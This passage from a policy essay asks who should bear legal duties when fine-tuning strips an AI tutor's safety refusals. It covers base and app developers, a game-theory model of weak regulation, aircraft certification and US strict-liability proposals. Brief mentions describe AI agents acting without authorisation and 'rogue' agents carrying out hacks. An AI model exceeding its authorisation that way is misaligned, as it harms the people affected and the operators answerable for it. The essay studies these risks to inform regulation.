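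But the regulator might then have no power over the company that made the dangerous change. A base developer that faces penalties for its customers' mistakes may also forbid fine-tuning, or store customers' chats for long periods to prove that it monitored them. No developer can predict every modification, and Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models.

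The remaining option is to pass no new regulation and rely on official guidance and tort law, which includes negligence and product liability. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody listed in advance, and it burdens a company only after someone has been harmed. Guidance needs no legislation, could help small companies press their suppliers for information, and might influence what courts regard as reasonable care. But victims know much less than the companies about how a model works, case law develops slowly, and companies short of money may ignore guidance that nobody enforces.

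### What they recommend, and whom it would miss

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance for both base and downstream developers now. When governments regulate base developers, they should require those companies to consider how customers might modify their models. Governments should also monitor harm from modified models, and impose duties on downstream developers only if a serious risk remains.

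They outline a test for which companies would have those last duties. A company would be covered only if the original model was regulated, and if the company had intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risk. Covered companies would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

A regime for the most powerful models would probably not bind the tutoring company, because its 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be covered and the company altered the safeguards without knowing it. An explicit warning from the base developer could give the company "reason to believe", but its model would still be too small. That is sensible for a regime aimed at biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For children's products, though, a duty that depends on knowledge could exempt companies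 that don't know their safeguards have changed because they never test their models.

The suggested guidance has a similar weakness. It would tell companies to assess a modification if they *suspect* it has increased risk. The tutoring company suspected nothing, so for a product like this, the guidance should require an assessment after every round of fine-tuning.

Their recommendation is cautious largely because the evidence is thin. They acknowledge that verifiable examples of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce". This may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury, because reporters seldom ask whether anyone had modified the model, or because the harm is rare. The laboratory experiments show that refusals can weaken, but not how often a child acts on the result.

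Scarce evidence is a good argument against licensing thousands of small companies, but a much weaker one against requiring a $1,500 screening test, which would pay for itself even if serious losses of safety behaviour were uncommon. Governments also cannot learn from injuries if nobody can trace the model involved. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers might have to keep a record of the original model and their changes to it, much as EU food businesses must record whom they bought from and sold to.

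### The comparison with aircraft

An aeroplane cannot enter commercial service in the United States or the EU without a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. If another company wants to fit new wingtips to save fuel, it needs a *supplemental type certificate*. To get one, it must test and document how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft, not just prove that they are well made. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly, and may require a new type certificate for a fundamental redesign.

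Williams and colleagues compare the base model to a certified aircraft and the tutoring data to a new wingtip. The tutoring dialogues may be excellent, but the test is whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after being trained on them. The company that fine-tunes the model runs this test, using the base model's approved performance as the baseline.

The comparison with aircraft fits badly in two ways. Most base models have no equivalent of a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design, and there is no agreed safety standard for a model's conversations with a 14-year-old. More importantly, an engineer can often tell from the drawings whether a change to an aircraft is minor, but nobody can reliably tell from a set of training dialogues whether fine-tuning is minor. Regulators who wanted to treat minor fine-tuning lightly would therefore have to identify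 it with a quick test of the tuned model.

### A game between two companies

Rules for one company can also change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its players are a *generalist*, which corresponds to the base developer, and a *specialist*, which corresponds to the app company. They move in a fixed order:

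1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either company, for both or for neither.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The base developer builds a model with safety level $\beta_0$.
4. The app company adapts it and brings it to a final level $\beta_1$, which cannot be lower than $\beta_0$.

Either company may drop out, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise the profits of the base developer ($U_G$) and the app company ($U_D$) are

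$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, $\delta$ is the base developer's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how much safety costs each company. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the base developer builds in a safety level of 0.25 and the app company adds another 0.25, because further safety would cost each company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety level is then 0.50, and each company earns a profit of $0.5 \times 0.50 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$.

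Now suppose the law requires only the app company to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is below the product's current level. This rule makes the product less safe, because the base developer can now invest nothing and leave the app company to meet the requirement alone. The base developer then earns half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than it earned before. The app company also receives 0.20, but it spends $0.40^2 = 0.16$ to comply and keeps only 0.04.

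| Minimum safety level | Base developer builds | Final safety | Base developer's profit | App company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the app company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the app company | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the base developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the base developer and 1.00 for the app company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

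The top and bottom rows match the paper's worked example, and the others apply its formulas to different minimums. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the app company backfires. A minimum of 0.60 raises safety, but the base developer does just enough to keep the app company in business and takes all the profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive some revenue and costs have this form, there is a weak minimum for the app company alone that makes the product less safe. There is also a pair of slightly higher minimums, one for each company, that makes the product safer and both companies richer.

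Even if both companies gain from higher safety, they cannot secure it by agreement without a law, because the base developer has to act first. Suppose it builds a model with a safety level of 0.50 because the app company has promised to raise it to 1.00. Once the model exists, the app company does better by stopping at 0.75, where it earns 0.31 instead of 0.25. The base developer is left with 0.13, less than if it had never trusted the promise. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promise credible.

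### How far the game applies to the tutor

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says that the game does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or some other instrument. He compares the problem to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

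The game also leaves out what injured the pupil, an app company accidentally removing a model's safety behaviour. In the game, the app company can only add safety or leave it unchanged, and a larger investment by the base developer always helps. But a tutoring company could receive a very safe model and remove its safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on photosynthesis lessons. A duty on the app company is therefore more important than it appears in the game.

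Another assumption is that safer products earn more. Schools can't see whether a tutor's refusals survived fine-tuning, so they may not pay more for one that kept them. If a base developer earned nothing from safety and invested nothing in it, a weak rule couldn't reduce that investment. Real base developers also sell to thousands of customers in different industries. A developer is unlikely to cut its safety training because a single state requires homework tutors to pass a test, though it might drop a service that only those tutors use, such as checking fine-tuned models for advice on eating disorders.

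The percentages in an actual market are unknown, but the warning about weak rules is useful. A weak rule might require a test of 30 easy questions that most tuned models already pass. If the rule applied only to the app company, a host could cite the app company's certificate for passing and stop running its own, better test.

### The American argument over strict liability

In the United States, much of the debate in autumn 2026 was about strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm without proof that they were careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for it after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. He compares it to laws in many places that make the owner of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, pay for any injury it causes, even if the owner took every precaution.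 Strict liability goes further than product liability, where the victim must still show that the product was defective. Under strict liability, the pupil's family would need to prove only that the tutor caused the injury.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, support making developers financially responsible for safety but argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. It is also unsettled how responsibility is divided between the developer and the business or person using the model.

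Most of the new proposals address harms unlike those a homework tutor might cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the bill's supporters want to give makers and users of advanced models more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents and other harms. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A starvation plan is neither a hack nor a "catastrophic" risk of that kind,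 so a family harmed by one might gain nothing from these laws and could lose a state rule that helped it.

Two other proposals might apply to the tutor. Wu explains that Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, so whether it covers the tutor would depend largely on whether a tutor that only answers questions counts as an agent. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 is a better fit because it covers AI systems generally. Stan reports that the Senate draft with a duty of care for AI firms would also let the federal government block unsafe models. That power is designed for the release of powerful new models, so it is unlikely to be used on a small tutor.

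### Open weights and small firms

Kahn mentions three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it might curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two matter a great deal to a company that builds AI tutors.

A host that expects to pay for its customers' accidents can charge more for children's products, ask for test results or refuse a risky customer, because it knows who its customers are and holds their tuned models. The publisher of open weights can do none of this. It receives no fees to set aside for claims, and it cannot tell a careful tutoring company from someone deliberately removing the model's refusals. If it had to pay for every injury involving any version of its model, its safest choice might be to stop publishing. Small companies would then have to rent models from a few large hosts.

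An American family might struggle to enforce a judgment against a publisher in another country, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Strict liability for all publishers could therefore burden American ones most, while app companies switched to foreign models.

The concern that liability would push base developers into their customers' markets is also plausible. A base developer that must pay for mistakes in other companies' tutors may prefer to build its own, which it can fully control. This could improve safety, since one company would then see both the model and the pupils, but it would also leave schools with fewer suppliers. Duties on app companies can also reduce the number of suppliers, because a ten-person start-up cannot afford a compliance department as a large publisher can.

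*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using lawsuits as the main way to govern how companies develop the most advanced models, because judges and juries without special expertise would set the first real standards and the whole industry would face years of uncertainty. But the paper expects tort law to be useful where companies deploy AI. The tutor is one such deployment, and juries are used to deciding whether a company took enough care with a product for children.

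These objections don't rule out every duty for publishers of open weights. The law could require them to test a few typical fine-tuning jobs and publish the results without making them pay for every injury. A university group could reasonably owe less than a large company, perhaps only a clear warning that nobody has tested the model's refusals after fine-tuning.

### The options applied to the tutor

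How well each option works depends on whether a host sees the tuned model.

| Legal rule | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the app company only | It tests the tutor, but cannot change the host's training method and may lose the host's checks | It can test, retrain and repair the model itself, if it has the skill |
| Duties on the base developer only | A developer that is also the host can compare refusals before and after tuning and block a bad model, but may not know that the users are children | It can test typical tuning runs and warn, but never sees the tutor |
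| Tort law and guidance | The family can sue two companies, and the host has much of the evidence | The app company may be the only realistic defendant, and may be unable to pay |
| Strict liability for the base developer | The family has a solvent defendant, and the price of tuning rises | The family may have a solvent defendant, but publishers may withdraw their models |
| Duties on both | Each tests what it understands best | The publisher tests once and warns, and the app company tests every release |

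When the base developer hosts the fine-tuning, the case for binding both it and the app company is strong. The developer can easily compare the model's refusals before and after training, but it should not have to guess what worries a tutoring app's 14-year-old users. The app company should supply those test questions and run the final test on the finished tutor. If a separate cloud company hosts the fine-tuning, the duty to compare refusals should fall on that company, because the base developer may have no access to the tuned model.

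When a model's weights are open, the app company has to bear most of the legal responsibility. Only it has the tuned model, so no rule for the publisher can replace the app company's own testing. The law should still require the publisher to study typical fine-tuning and warn about the results. That duty costs much less to meet, and without it every small company would have to discover the same weakness for itself. Requiring the app company to carry insurance for bodily injury would address the risk that it cannot pay, and would fit this case better than making the publisher cover the shortfall.

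Small companies need a lighter duty, but the number of users at risk is a better way to decide who gets it than the number of employees. Williams and colleagues point out that a company's size is a poor proxy for risk. Three people can build an app that a million children use. In the earlier negligence example, the full test was not worth its cost for an app with 1,000 pupils, but the $1,500 screening test would be if the company repaired or withdrew a tutor that failed it.
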